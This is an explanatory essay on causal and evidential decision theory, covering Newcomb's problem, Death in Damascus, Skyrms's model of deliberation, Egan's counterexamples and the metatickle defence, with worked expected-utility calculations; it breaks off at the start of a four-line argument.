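# Causal decision theory and agents who control how they decide in Newcomb-type problems

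## What do causal and evidential decision theory tell an agent whose choice has been predicted?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. The standard advice is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Philosophers disagree about which probabilities to use. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of each outcome given that the agent performs the act, so it rates an act by everything the act is evidence of. Causal decision theory (CDT) considers only what the act would bring about. The two theories usually give the same advice, because acts are usually good evidence of what they cause.

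EDT and CDT can recommend different acts when an act is evidence of something it does not cause. In Newcomb-type problems, a predictor has forecast the agent's choice and already acted on the forecast. An agent following EDT takes into account the evidence its choice gives about that forecast, while one following CDT ignores it. The debate over which theory is right is more than fifty years old, and much of it assumes an agent who simply picks from a menu of acts. Real agents also notice which way they are leaning, toss coins, make resolutions and think about how they think, and a good predictor might foresee any of this. Whether CDT's recommendation is still right for such agents is a further question, and answering it requires understanding the basic dispute first.

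### The two boxes

The physicist William Newcomb invented the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). Nozick asks the reader to imagine "a being in whose power to predict your choices you have enormous confidence". A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left that box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows these rules but not the forecast.

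| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The rows are the agent's acts. The columns are states, which are ways the world might be. The act and the state together determine what the agent gets. An agent's credence in a state is its degree of belief that the state holds, expressed as a probability. Utility measures how much the agent values an outcome, and here one dollar counts as one unit.

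Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, sets out the conditions that keep the problem from becoming an easier one. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. The agent plays once, cares only about the money from that round, and has no reputation to build. It also has ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes. Neal regards this last condition as crucial because earlier thinking might influence the prediction, and then the two theories would no longer clearly conflict.

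### Two ways of adding up

Write P(S | A) for the agent's credence in state S on the supposition that it performs act A, and u(A, S) for the utility of doing A when S holds. The evidential value of an act is

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S)

and its causal expected utility is

U(A) = Σ P(S) × u(A, S)

where each sum runs over the states. The letters come from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who drew the contrast in 1978: V measures how welcome the news of an act would be, and U how effectively the act serves the agent's goals. In the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow's gloss (Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*), EDT picks the act that gives the best news about the world and CDT the act that does most to improve it.

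Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever way people choose. Then

V(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

V(two boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

and EDT favours one box by a wide margin. For the causal sum, let p be the agent's credence, as it deliberates, that the million is there:

U(one box) = p × 1,000,000

U(two boxes) = p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

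Taking both boxes comes out ahead by 1,000 whether p is 0.01 or 0.99. The predictor's accuracy can affect p but not that margin.

The theories can disagree even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance. If the predictor's accuracy is a, one-boxing has the higher V when a × 1,000,000 is greater than (1 − a) × 1,001,000 + a × 1,000, which simplifies to a greater than 0.5005. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), the philosopher David Lewis averages the predictor's estimated accuracy over the two choices and gives the general threshold as (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. If the predictor is right 60% of the time, V is 600,000 for one box and 401,000 for two. Neal argues that present-day technology could produce a predictor accurate enough to make the theories disagree, using ordinary statistical patterns.

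The states in the causal formula must be ones that the agent's choice does not affect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a lazy student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he stays in bed. This is bad reasoning because studying affects whether he passes, but the formula for U leads to the same conclusion if "pass" and "fail" are used as the states.

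Lewis fixed this by building the causal facts into the states. A dependency hypothesis fully specifies how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on its present acts. For the student, one hypothesis is that he would pass if he studied and fail if he didn't, and another is that he would pass regardless. Studying doesn't affect which of these is true, so it makes sense to weigh them by his unconditional credence. If he gives enough weight to the hypothesis on which studying makes the difference, he should study. In Newcomb's problem, only two dependency hypotheses are relevant. Either the million is in the box whatever the agent takes, or the box is empty whatever the agent takes. These match the two columns of the table, which is why the simple calculation above was legitimate. By contrast, Gallow points out in *Riches and Rationality* that an evidentialist can use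 any set of states, provided exactly one of them must hold.

"Causal decision theory" now names a family of theories. As Weatherson (2024) uses the term in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, these theories agree on a verdict about dominance but disagree about problems in which no act is dominant.

### The argument from dominance

One act dominates another when it does better in every state. Two-boxing does better by $1,000 whether or not the million is there, so the agent doesn't need to know which state it is in, or even have a credence about it. The dominance principle applies here because the contents of the opaque box don't depend on what the agent does, unlike the states in the lazy student's appeal to dominance.

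According to Lewis in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), one-boxers rely on indicative conditionals, reasoning that if they take one box they will be millionaires, and if they take both they won't. Two-boxers rely on counterfactual conditionals, reasoning that someone who takes both would have been a thousand dollars poorer had they taken only one. If the predictor is reliable, an agent can be confident of both, so the two sides can accept the same facts and still disagree about which kind of conditional should guide choice.

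Some philosophers think that a predictor who is certain to be right strengthens the case for one-boxing, because the agent then seems to be choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,000. Causalists answer that certainty changes nothing essential, a reply the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Howard Sobel. A one-boxer who is sure to get $1,000,000 would still have had $1,001,000 by taking both boxes. This reply requires the agent to take seriously an outcome that it is certain will not occur, which one-boxers tend to resist. Causalists see nothing odd in this, since any deliberation involves comparing what one does with what one is sure not to do.

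### "Why ain'cha rich?"

If many people play against the 99% predictor, the one-boxers will average about $990,000 each and the two-boxers about $11,000. This raises a challenge to two-boxers: if they're so smart, why ain't they rich? Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, call this the best-known argument for EDT. It has force because causal decision theorists can calculate these averages in advance and still take the option they expect to be associated with smaller winnings.

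Lewis, a two-boxer, replied that two-boxers had never turned down a million: "When we made our choices, there were no millions to be had." He said the predictor had reserved the riches for people who choose irrationally. Gibbard and Harper had already argued that if someone is good at predicting behaviour and pays a lot for predicted irrationality, irrational people will do well. Lewis preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" them, to avoid suggesting that the irrational choice produced the money. James Joyce later defended the same reply.

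*Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, by Wells, describes a case called Bluecomb, in which an observer puts $1 million in the opaque box for anyone it judges to have blue eyes. Blue-eyed Blue takes one box every month and gets rich, while green-eyed Green takes both and stays poor. Blue gives up $1,000 each month and is rich because of the opportunities that come with blue eyes, so Green's poverty doesn't show that Green chooses badly. Wells thinks that one-boxers in Newcomb's problem are in Blue's position. If the predictor works from a brain scan, they tend to have the neural property that it rewards.

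An evidentialist can answer that eye colour is the wrong comparison. Green knows the colour of his eyes before he chooses, so his choice tells him nothing new about the box, and he should take both boxes under EDT, as under CDT. In Newcomb's problem, the choice gives the agent new evidence about what is in the box. Gallow presents the exchange as a conversation between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes both. Chloe brings up Fred, who played a version with both boxes transparent, saw a million in one of them, and left the $1,000 behind. Fred ended up richer than Erica, who saw an empty box when she played that version. Erica agrees that he was a fool but denies that his case counts against her. She says two people face the same choice only if they have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. Her winnings can't be compared with Fred's, because he could see a million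 and she could see an empty box, but they can be compared with Chloe's, because she and Chloe had the same evidence in front of the opaque box.

Chloe thinks a fair comparison of the acts would cover a long run in which both players find the million equally often, and in any such run two-boxing earns $1,000 more per round. Erica thinks the share of full boxes should vary with the choice, as it would if each of them really played repeatedly. Chloe's comparison is equivalent to the formula for U and Erica's to the formula for V, so the riches argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who has not already picked a formula. Wells makes a related complaint about versions of the argument that assume rational agents maximise expected return, since expected return in that sense is V.

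Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, has tried to break the tie by attacking the claim that two-boxers lacked the opportunity. *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* (Ahmed 2019) borrows from the free-will literature, where Harry Frankfurt described agents who cannot do otherwise because someone stands ready to intervene. In Ahmed's case, Jones can press button O, which pays $1,000, or button M, which pays nothing. Jones is never about to press M unless a certain pattern has first appeared in his brain, and another man, Black, has a chip in Jones's brain that detects this pattern. If the chip detects it, Black reprograms the machine so that either button pays an extra million. Jones knows all this. The pattern never appears, and Jones presses O and collects $1,000.

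This is a Newcomb problem, and pressing O dominates. Ahmed argues that Jones had an opportunity to get the million. Jones had the opportunity to press M, because Black never interfered with which button he pressed, and Black's arrangements ensured that Jones had no opportunity to press M without getting a million. The second claim is the weak point. Ahmed supports it by analogy with Frankfurt's cases, in which many philosophers accept that a bystander's readiness to step in removes an alternative even if he never does step in. Someone who rejects that judgement can keep Lewis's reply. Ahmed therefore presents the result as a conditional, and it is a problem for causalists who want to keep both the judgement and Lewis's reply.

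Lewis called the dispute a standoff and did not think his reply should convert anybody. He asked whether both sides could at least agree that a good enough predictor can enrich the irrational, whatever rationality turns out to be, and concluded with regret that they could not. If a predictor announced that it would leave a million for anyone it expected to choose irrationally by EDT's standard, theaforementioned choice would have the best expected news and would therefore be rational by that standard, which is a contradiction. An evidentialist can never knowingly face a predictor who pays for evidential irrationality, and so has no reason to agree with the causalist on this point.

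Later causalists have looked for cases in which evidentialists are the ones who end up poorer. Wells describes a game in which a fair coin settles what is in a box before any predictor arrives, so everyone faces the same odds. Evidentialists in this game pay $2,000 to avoid looking at a light, because they foresee that looking would lead them to make a purchase they now hope not to make, while causalists look at the light and pay nothing to do so. *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (Ahmed 2020) responds that Wells has not described any single decision problem in which evidentialists do worse, and that they do at least as well as causalists under each of four ways of specifying the game. Part of the problem is that the two kinds of player expect their later selves to choose differently, so they do not start with the same evidence.

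Weatherson built a game to avoid that complaint. Only the player sees how a fair coin lands. The player announces Up or Down, and a demon who has predicted the player's whole strategy then guesses how the coin fell. Everyone should say Up on heads. On tails, an evidentialist says Down, expecting 44 units of utility rather than 34. But the demon can then infer the coin's result from the announcement, and the evidentialist averages 42 over the whole game. A follower of Gallow's version of CDT says Up either way, so the demon learns nothing from the announcement. It sometimes guesses wrongly on heads, which gives the player 400 units, and the player averages 127.

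Weatherson does not conclude that EDT is false. The two players differ on only one decision, and the size of that 400 is irrelevant to it. If the amount were below 60, the evidentialist would come out ahead. He thinks long-run winnings measure which theory an agent would have been best off adopting at the start, not how well it chose when the time came. That seems right, and it limits what the taunt can prove against two-boxing. It also raises a possible problem for the causalist, because some agents have some control over how they decide.

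### Four kinds of control, and when they operate

The simplest kind of control is reacting to one's own leanings. An agent that notices itself leaning towards two boxes gains evidence that the predictor forecast two-boxing. If its credence that it will take one box is q, then with the 99% predictor its credence that the million is there is 0.99q + 0.01(1 − q). When it is nearly sure it will take one box, the causal utilities are close to 990,000 for one box and 991,000 for two. When it is nearly sure it will take both, they are close to 10,000 and 11,000. Noticing its leanings can greatly lower the amount the agent expects to win, but the causal utility of taking two boxes is always 1,000 higher. In an unstable problem, by contrast, leaning towards any act makes another act look better, so an agent that keeps reacting may have trouble settling on one.

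Randomising is different because it may prevent the predictor from foreseeing the choice. It does not help a causalist in Newcomb's problem. Letting a fair coin decide between one box and two gives up the extra thousand half the time, which loses 500 in expectation compared with taking both. In the original statement of the problem, the opaque box also stays empty if the predictor foresees the agent choosing at random. A coin is more useful when the predictor has tried to put something bad wherever the agent will reach, and can foresee the agent's picks but not the toss.

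An agent may also be able to settle in advance how it will decide, by training itself into a habit or by binding itself so that it cannot revise the choice. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) distinguishes an agent with extra acts available, each of which settles the later choices at once, from an agent with the willpower to carry out any plan it makes. In both cases, the causal verdict depends on whether the agent commits before or after the prediction. Suppose the agent can make itself a reliable one-boxer before the predictor examines it, and the predictor detects this with 99% accuracy. Becoming a one-boxer then helps to cause the prediction, and its causal expected utility is 990,000, against 11,000 for becoming a two-boxer. These match the evidential figures given earlier, and a causal decision theorist should want the change. If the agent makes the same commitment after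 the boxes have been filled, it only loses $1,000. Causalists can therefore hold, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box and irrational to one-box. One-boxers may find this uncomfortable, but the two claims are consistent because they concern different acts at different times.

An agent can also treat its decision procedure as the thing the predictor predicted, and ask what that procedure should output given that the predictor has in some sense already consulted it. The Alignment Forum's entry *Newcomb's Problem* describes this as deciding as though one were choosing the logical output of one's decision algorithm. That output affects both the forecast and the act, so the agent prefers it to be "one box". The agent need not have bound itself beforehand. It faces boxes that are already full or empty, and claims a kind of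 influence that the causal formula does not recognise.

Whether control comes before or after the prediction is a convenient test of whether the prediction depends on it. Lewis insisted that the timing is inessential, since the prediction could be made during the choice or even afterwards, provided the choice had no effect on it. He also observed that the predictor could work by making a replica of the agent and watching what it did, and that the replica could be another person, a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus. Another prisoner who thinks much as the agent does would also serve, so Lewis treated the Prisoner's Dilemma as two Newcomb problems side by side. For habits and commitments, dependence is usually easy to determine, because the predictor either examined the agent after they changed or did not. Leanings and coin tosses come after the prediction, but a predictor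 who foresees how the agent will react to its own leanings may have taken that reaction into account. Replicas are harder to classify. If the predictor ran one yesterday, the agent's act today cannot change what it did, but Neal argues that an agent facing such a predictor may be unable to tell whether it is the original or the replica, and a replica's choice does cause the prediction.

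## What happens when an agent's leaning towards an act changes how good the act looks?

In Newcomb's problem, a causalist's leanings never change which act looks better to it. In an unstable problem they do, because an agent that starts to favour an act gets evidence that the act will turn out badly.

### Death in Damascus

The best-known case is *Death in Damascus*, which Gibbard and Harper discussed in the same 1978 paper where they contrasted U and V. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo that night, and Death finds him there the next day. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. Somerset Maugham used a version of the story in a 1930s play, and Armendt (2019) notes in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* that other versions date from the ninth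 century or earlier.

Gibbard and Harper made the story into a decision problem by letting the man know how Death works. Death keeps an appointment book, compiled weeks in advance from highly reliable predictions, and a person dies if and only if the book names the city he is in. The man can't change what is in the book, so under CDT he should weigh his options by his credences about its contents. If he thinks the book probably names Damascus, he should go to Aleppo. But once he expects to go to Aleppo, he has strong evidence that the book names Aleppo, so staying in Damascus looks better, and once he expects to stay, Aleppo looks better again. The problem is unstable, and since neither act dominates the other, causalists can't settle it the way they settle Newcomb's problem.

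In *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, Khan (2023) uses a version in which survival is worth 10, death is worth 0 and the journey subtracts 1. Death predicts correctly 99% of the time, whichever city the agent chooses.

| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 10 |
| Flee | 9 | −1 |

For an evidentialist, staying is clearly better, because Death will probably find the agent in either city and staying saves the fare. V is 0.1 for staying and −0.9 for fleeing.

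The causalist's difficulty can be stated using the idea of a ratifiable act, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey introduced. An act is ratifiable if it still has the highest causal expected utility on the supposition that the agent has chosen it. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, makes this exact. Let

U(B | A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(B, S)

be the causal expected utility that act B would have if the agent learned that it was going to do A. Then A is ratifiable if U(A | A) is at least as great as U(B | A) for every available act B.

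If the agent has chosen to stay, its credence that Death is in Aleppo is 0.01, so staying has a value of 0.1 and fleeing has a value of 8.9. If it has chosen to flee, that credence is 0.99, so staying has a value of 9.9 and fleeing has a value of −0.9. Neither act is ratifiable. In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable, because it looks better whichever act the agent supposes it has chosen.

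According to Khan, Gibbard and Harper thought CDT was right not to settle the Damascus case, but the man must still decide before morning.

### Skyrms's model of deliberation

Brian Skyrms, one of the founders of CDT, treated the back-and-forth as a process that might settle. He introduced the approach in a 1982 paper and developed it in his book *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990). The fullest short account is Harper's *Dynamic Deliberation* (1993).

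At each stage, the agent has some credence in each of the acts it might end up doing. These credences are its current leanings, and they are evidence about what the predictor forecast. In Khan's example, let f be the agent's credence that it will flee, and d its credence that Death is in Aleppo. Then

d = 0.99f + 0.01(1 − f) = 0.01 + 0.98f

The agent uses d to work out the causal expected utility of each act:

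U(stay) = 10d

U(flee) = 9(1 − d) − d = 9 − 10d

The agent also calculates the utility of its current leanings by averaging the utilities of the acts, weighted by its credence that it will do each one. Skyrms calls this average the utility of the status quo. The agent then becomes more confident that it will do the acts with higher utility than the status quo. Its new leanings give it new evidence about the prediction, so it repeats the calculation.

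An agent that finds that fleeing looks better has a reason to expect to flee, because it knows that it will act on its expected utilities. But its current expected utilities are only an estimate of the ones it will have when it acts, and in an unstable problem it has grounds to expect them to change. So it should shift its leanings gradually, instead of concluding at once that it will do whatever currently looks best.

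Skyrms leaves open exactly how far the leanings move at each stage. He requires only that the rule "seek the good", which means two things. It may raise the credence of an act only if that act beats the status quo, and it must raise the total credence of all the acts that do. One rule that he studied borrows a construction John Nash used to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium. Let G(A) be the amount by which U(A) exceeds the utility of the status quo, or zero if it doesn't exceed it. Then

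new P(A) = (k × P(A) + G(A)) / (k + Σ G(B))

where the sum runs over all the acts, and k is a positive number that sets the pace. A larger k makes the agent adjust more slowly.

An agent with k = 10 starts out 80% sure it will stay. Its credence that Death is in Aleppo is 0.206, so staying is worth 2.06 and fleeing 6.94. The status quo is worth 0.8 × 2.06 + 0.2 × 6.94 = 3.036. Fleeing is worth 3.904 more than that, so the agent's credence in fleeing rises to (2 + 3.904)/(10 + 3.904), or about 0.425. The next few steps are much smaller.

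| Step | Credence in fleeing | Credence that Death is in Aleppo | U(stay) | U(flee) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.206 | 2.06 | 6.94 |
| 1 | 0.425 | 0.426 | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| 2 | 0.440 | 0.441 | 4.41 | 4.59 |
| 3 | 0.445 | 0.447 | 4.47 | 4.53 |
| 4 | 0.448 | 0.449 | 4.49 | 4.51 |
| Limit | 0.449 | 0.450 | 4.50 | 4.50 |

If an agent starts out 80% sure it will flee, its probability of fleeing falls to 0.516, then 0.483, then 0.468, approaching the same point from the other side.

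The end point follows from the utilities alone. Staying and fleeing are equally good when 10d = 9 − 10d, so d must be 0.45. The equation for d then gives f = 0.44/0.98, or about 0.449. Khan also finds that the utilities are equal at 0.45, but gives the credence in fleeing as 0.474, which doesn't fit the payoffs. An agent with that credence would think Death 47.5% likely to be in Aleppo, and would value staying at 4.75 and fleeing at 4.25, so it would keep shifting towards staying. The figure 0.474 would be correct if Death never made mistakes and being caught in Aleppo were no worse than being caught in Damascus. The error doesn't affect Khan's main argument, which is about EDT.

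At 0.449 the agent has reached a deliberation equilibrium, where further thought changes nothing. Harper reports Skyrms's result that an equilibrium for one rule that seeks the good is an equilibrium for every other such rule. The choice of k and of the Nash formula therefore doesn't affect where the equilibria are, but it can affect whether the agent reaches one. With k set to 1, the agent that began at 0.2 jumps to 0.837, falls to 0.114, then jumps to 0.870, and its swings get wider. Armendt explains that in this problem the agent is sure to converge if it adjusts continuously, or if it adjusts in separate steps that shrink suitably over time. Some problems with more acts have no such guarantee.

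The agent ends undecided, giving positive credence to both acts and regarding them as equally good. Each act is worth 4.5 if the agent holds its opinion about Death's whereabouts fixed and ignores the further evidence the act would provide. CDT always values acts this way, including at equilibrium. The agent doesn't expect to get 4.5, because it still believes that Death is 99% likely to be waiting wherever it goes. Weighting the two V figures by its credence in each act gives an expected payoff of about −0.35. Deliberation has brought the agent's opinion about Death's whereabouts into line with its opinion about what it will do.

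### The same process in other problems

Newcomb's problem gives a different result. Let s be the agent's credence that it will take one box. Taking both boxes is always worth 1,000 more than taking one, so it beats the status quo by 1,000 × s. If k is 1,000, the Nash rule turns s into s/(1 + s). An agent that starts evenly divided has a credence in one-boxing of 1/2, then 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on, reaching 1/100 after 98 steps. As this credence falls, the agent also becomes less confident that the million is there. At the start it values one box at 500,000 and two at 501,000. By the 98th step the values are 19,800 and 20,800. Because the gap stays at 1,000, deliberation can't settle on anything short of taking both boxes. A different k would change only the speed, and any agent that starts undecided ends up at two-boxing.

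Skyrms shows that an agent with enough self-knowledge doesn't need to go through these steps. Suppose it knows that it will finish deliberating and then do whatever has the highest causal expected utility, and also knows how it would break any tie. It can then be certain from the outset that it will choose a ratifiable act. In Newcomb's problem only two-boxing is ratifiable, so before it starts deliberating, the agent is already sure that it will take both boxes.

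In an unstable problem the same assumptions can't all be true. In Skyrms's example, a "mean demon" is certain to predict the agent's act and imposes a loss of 50 for the first act and 100 for the second. The agent would lose nothing by doing the act the demon didn't predict. Neither act is ratifiable, so the agent can't coherently be sure both that it will maximise expected utility and how it would break a tie. If it doesn't know how it would break a tie, it can still be sure that it will maximise, but only if its credence is exactly 2/3 in the first act and 1/3 in the second. The acts are then tied, so whatever it does will count as maximising.

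Leanings can also reinforce themselves. Skyrms also describes a "nice demon", who rewards the agent for doing what it was predicted to do, paying 1 for the first act and 2 for the second. If the agent starts out 90% sure that it will do the first act, that act is worth 0.9 to it and the second only 0.2. It therefore becomes surer that it will do the first act, and ends up doing it and getting 1. If it had started out less than 2/3 sure of the first act, it would have ended up doing the second and getting 2. Both acts are ratifiable, and which one the agent does depends on how sure it was of each at the start.

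Harper found the dependence on starting points troubling in games between two people. In one of his examples, the first player can take a safe 0.6 or choose one of two risky moves, L and R. If the first player takes a risk, the second must reply without knowing which move was chosen. L pays the first player 1 if the reply is favourable and 0 if not, while R pays 0.8 or 0.2. When both players begin with equal credences in all their options, each risky move is worth 0.5, so the first player becomes more inclined to take the safe 0.6. L and R stay equally likely throughout, so the second player never gets a reason to prefer one reply to the other. The process ends with the first player taking the 0.6.

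Harper thinks rational players would do better. The second player's best reply to R would leave the first player with 0.2, less than the safe option gives, so the first player would never sensibly choose R. A second player who has to reply should therefore infer that the move was L and reply favourably, which gives the first player 1. Skyrms's process does not reach this outcome unless something rules out the even starting point. The example involves another reasoner, whereas Newcomb-type problems involve a fixed prediction, but it is still a reason not to treat an equilibrium as rational just because deliberation led there. The worry is smaller in Death in Damascus, since every starting point leads to the same equilibrium.

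### Egan's counterexamples

Andy Egan, a former causalist, thinks unstable problems show that CDT is false. In *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (Egan 2005), he accepts the usual objections to EDT, presents two cases that he considers just as damaging to CDT, and says he has no better theory to offer.

In the Murder Lesion problem, Mary is deciding whether to shoot Alfred. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing is worth −10 because he would find out, and not shooting is worth 0. She has practised, her gun is accurate and Alfred is slow, so she thinks she would probably hit him if she shot. But she also knows of a brain lesion that often leads people to attempt murder and spoils their aim. Most people who shoot have the lesion, and most of them miss.

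Egan specifies only that Mary's credence that a shot would hit is above one half, and that it is below one half conditional on her shooting. If these credences are 0.8 and 0.2, then U(shoot) is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, and V(shoot) is −6. On CDT, which ranks acts by U, she should shoot. Egan thinks shooting would plainly be irrational.

The Psychopath Button, which David Braddon-Mitchell suggested to Egan, has the same structure as Mary's case. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would much prefer a world without psychopaths, but he would rather live alongside them than die, and he is confident that only a psychopath would press such a button. Because he thinks he is unlikely to press it, he also thinks he is unlikely to be a psychopath, so CDT implies that he should press. Egan needs only one counterexample to CDT, and although he concedes that some people don't find it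 irrational for Mary to shoot, he reports that nearly everybody finds it irrational for Paul to press.

Egan argues that causal decision theory (CDT) fails to capture the idea that made it attractive, which is that agents should do what they expect to bring about the best results. CDT evaluates acts using the agent's initial views about what would cause what, and these can include views that the agent would abandon on learning what it was about to do. Egan argues that the result is a policy of choosing acts that one confidently expects to make things worse. In another of his cases, an infallible oracle tells someone that a rabid dog will bite them. The sensible response is to get vaccinated and wear thick clothes, but CDT may recommend poisoning the neighbours' dogs if the person thinks that this would prevent the bite and hasn't yet formed a view about whether they will try it.

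Some replies compare Egan's cases with Newcomb's problem. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that Egan's cases add nothing to the case against CDT, so anyone who isn't persuaded by Newcomb's problem shouldn't be persuaded by these cases either. Ahmed is a critic of CDT, but *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* defends the theory in a similar way, by appealing to what causalists already accept in Newcomb problems. The comparison has some force, since a two-boxer also does what they would be sorry to learn they were going to do. But a two-boxer who knows that they will take both boxes still thinks that taking both is better than taking one, whereas someone who knows that he will press the button thinks it would be better not to. A causalist can consistently object to the second situation without objecting to the first.

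### When may the agent stop deliberating?

Armendt replies that Egan has misread the theory. Given Mary's initial beliefs, shooting would be the right choice if she acted without further reflection. But once she prefers to shoot, she has evidence that she has the lesion, and given her new beliefs, under CDT she should not shoot. Egan applies CDT's verdict on Mary's earlier beliefs to a later Mary who expects to miss. Armendt suspects that the intuition against shooting comes from taking this one step of deliberation and then stopping. If Mary went a step further, she would notice that she is now inclined not to shoot, which suggests that she doesn't have the lesion and would hit after all. Wolfgang Schwarz similarly argues that a rational agent facing the button should become undecided about pressing it and unsure whether they are a psychopath.

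Armendt defends a theory whose advice keeps changing by comparing it to an adviser who receives a stream of relevant news and updates the advice without conceding that the earlier advice was wrong. This seems a fair defence of each piece of advice taken separately, but it leaves open which piece the agent should follow.

Armendt thinks the agent should follow the CDT recommendation that fits its beliefs when deliberation ends, whether the agent gets tired, runs out of time, reaches equilibrium or stops for some other reason. CDT applies in the same way at every moment, and Armendt thinks it needs no extra rule about when to act. Skyrms came close to this view when he allowed that an agent who sees that no act is ratifiable "may as well forget about ratifiability" and do what currently looks best. Paul Weirich's *Decisions in Dynamic Settings* (1986) likewise describes a version of Death in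 Damascus in which the rational choice is not ratifiable.

James Joyce adds that an agent must consider all freely available information relevant to a decision before acting. In an unstable problem, an agent that can easily observe its own leanings keeps getting new information of this kind until it reaches equilibrium. On this view, Mary's initial calculation uses her beliefs correctly, but she shouldn't act on it yet, because she would learn something relevant by thinking a little longer. Once she reaches equilibrium, shooting and not shooting are tied and she may pick either.

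Frank Arntzenius goes further in *No Regrets* (2007). He proposes Piaf's maxim, named after the singer Edith Piaf, which says that a rational person should never be able to predict that she will regret her decision. He also doubts that an ideally rational agent would ever have the wrong credences and need to deliberate its way out of them. On his view, such an agent is always in equilibrium, and Skyrms's step-by-step process only shows that an equilibrium exists. Arntzenius identifies having these equilibrium credences with performing a mixed act, which leads to each ordinary act with the corresponding probability. Plommer, in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* (2015), objects that in many of Egan's cases this depends on an incorrect way of calculating expected utility, and tentatively prefers Joyce's account.

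Armendt, Joyce and Arntzenius differ about an agent that has to choose in Khan's version of Death in Damascus while its credence in fleeing is still 0.2. Fleeing is worth 6.94 to it and staying 2.06, so Armendt holds that it should flee. If its credence had been 0.8, he would hold that it should stay. Joyce would tell either agent to keep thinking if that has no drawback, and then to pick whichever city it likes. Armendt expects that Joyce would let the agent act straight away if thinking longer had serious drawbacks, so the two disagree only about an agent that could have kept thinking without any. Arntzenius holds that an agent with a credence of 0.2 already falls short of ideal rationality. It should have had a credence of 0.449 all along, and should perform the mixed act that leads to fleeing about 45% of the time.

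Arntzenius also disagrees with Joyce and Armendt about regret. Whichever city the agent chooses, it will soon have reason to think that it should have chosen the other. Arntzenius counts foreseeable regret as a reason against an act. Joyce and Armendt don't, and Armendt points out that no ordinary act in an unstable problem could avoid it. Their position seems more reasonable here. If every available act leads to regret, foreseeing it doesn't help the agent choose among them, though it may be a good reason to want other options.

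Armendt plays down these differences because, on all three accounts, an agent who thinks for long enough will treat the acts as equally good. He also sees a practical difficulty for Joyce and Arntzenius, since the exact equilibrium can be hard to work out when the payoffs are uneven, and few people could do it while deciding. He suggests that an agent who recognises an unstable problem should "just pick", which all three accounts would allow.

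That advice works better in the Damascus case than in the button case. Suppose pressing is worth 10 to Paul if he isn't a psychopath and −100 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. Suppose he would be 95% sure he was a psychopath if he knew he would press, and 5% sure if he knew he wouldn't. When he is certain that he won't press, pressing is worth 0.05 × (−100) + 0.95 × 10 = 4.5, which is why CDT at first recommends it. The two options are tied when his credence that he will press is 1/22, or about 4.5%. His credence that he is a psychopath is then 1/11, and the chance of dying exactly cancels the chance of a better world. If he instead expects to just pick, and thinks he is as likely to press as not, pressing is worth −45 to him and he shouldn't do it, so he has to recognise that the tie holds only while he is almost certain that he won't press.

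The replies show that CDT doesn't require a reflective Paul to press the button, and that it forbids him to press whenever he thinks he probably will. But at the equilibrium, where his credence that he will press is 1/22, Armendt and Joyce would both permit him to press, and Arntzenius would have him do so about one time in 22. If Paul does press, he will immediately be 95% sure that he is about to die. Someone who shares Egan's intuition that pressing is irrational will not be satisfied to hear that it is optional.

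## Does knowing one's own deliberation make the two theories agree?

The deliberating agents described so far keep revising their opinion about what the predictor forecast, but they never revise their belief that the forecast probably matches what they end up doing. Some evidentialists think that an agent who knows its own mind well enough should give up that belief. It would then learn nothing new about the boxes from its act, and EDT would recommend taking both.

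### The metatickle defence

Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, introduces the argument with an agent that feels a tickle in its left little finger exactly when the million is in the opaque box. Once the agent has checked for the tickle, it knows what is in the box, so its choice gives it no further evidence about the contents. An evidentialist should therefore take both boxes whether or not it feels the tickle.

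Real agents have no such tickle, but the philosopher Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that a rational agent has a substitute, the metatickle, which is its knowledge of its own beliefs and desires. Khan illustrates it with a gene that causes both lung cancer and a liking for cigarettes, in a world where smoking itself is harmless. A causalist who enjoys smoking will smoke, while a simple evidentialist will abstain because smoking is a sign of the gene. Eells held that the gene can lead a rational person to smoke only by giving them beliefs and desires that favour smoking. Someone who already knows they have these beliefs and desires learns nothing more about the gene by smoking.

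Let A be the act of smoking, C the gene, S the cancer and T the metatickle. The argument then takes four lines:

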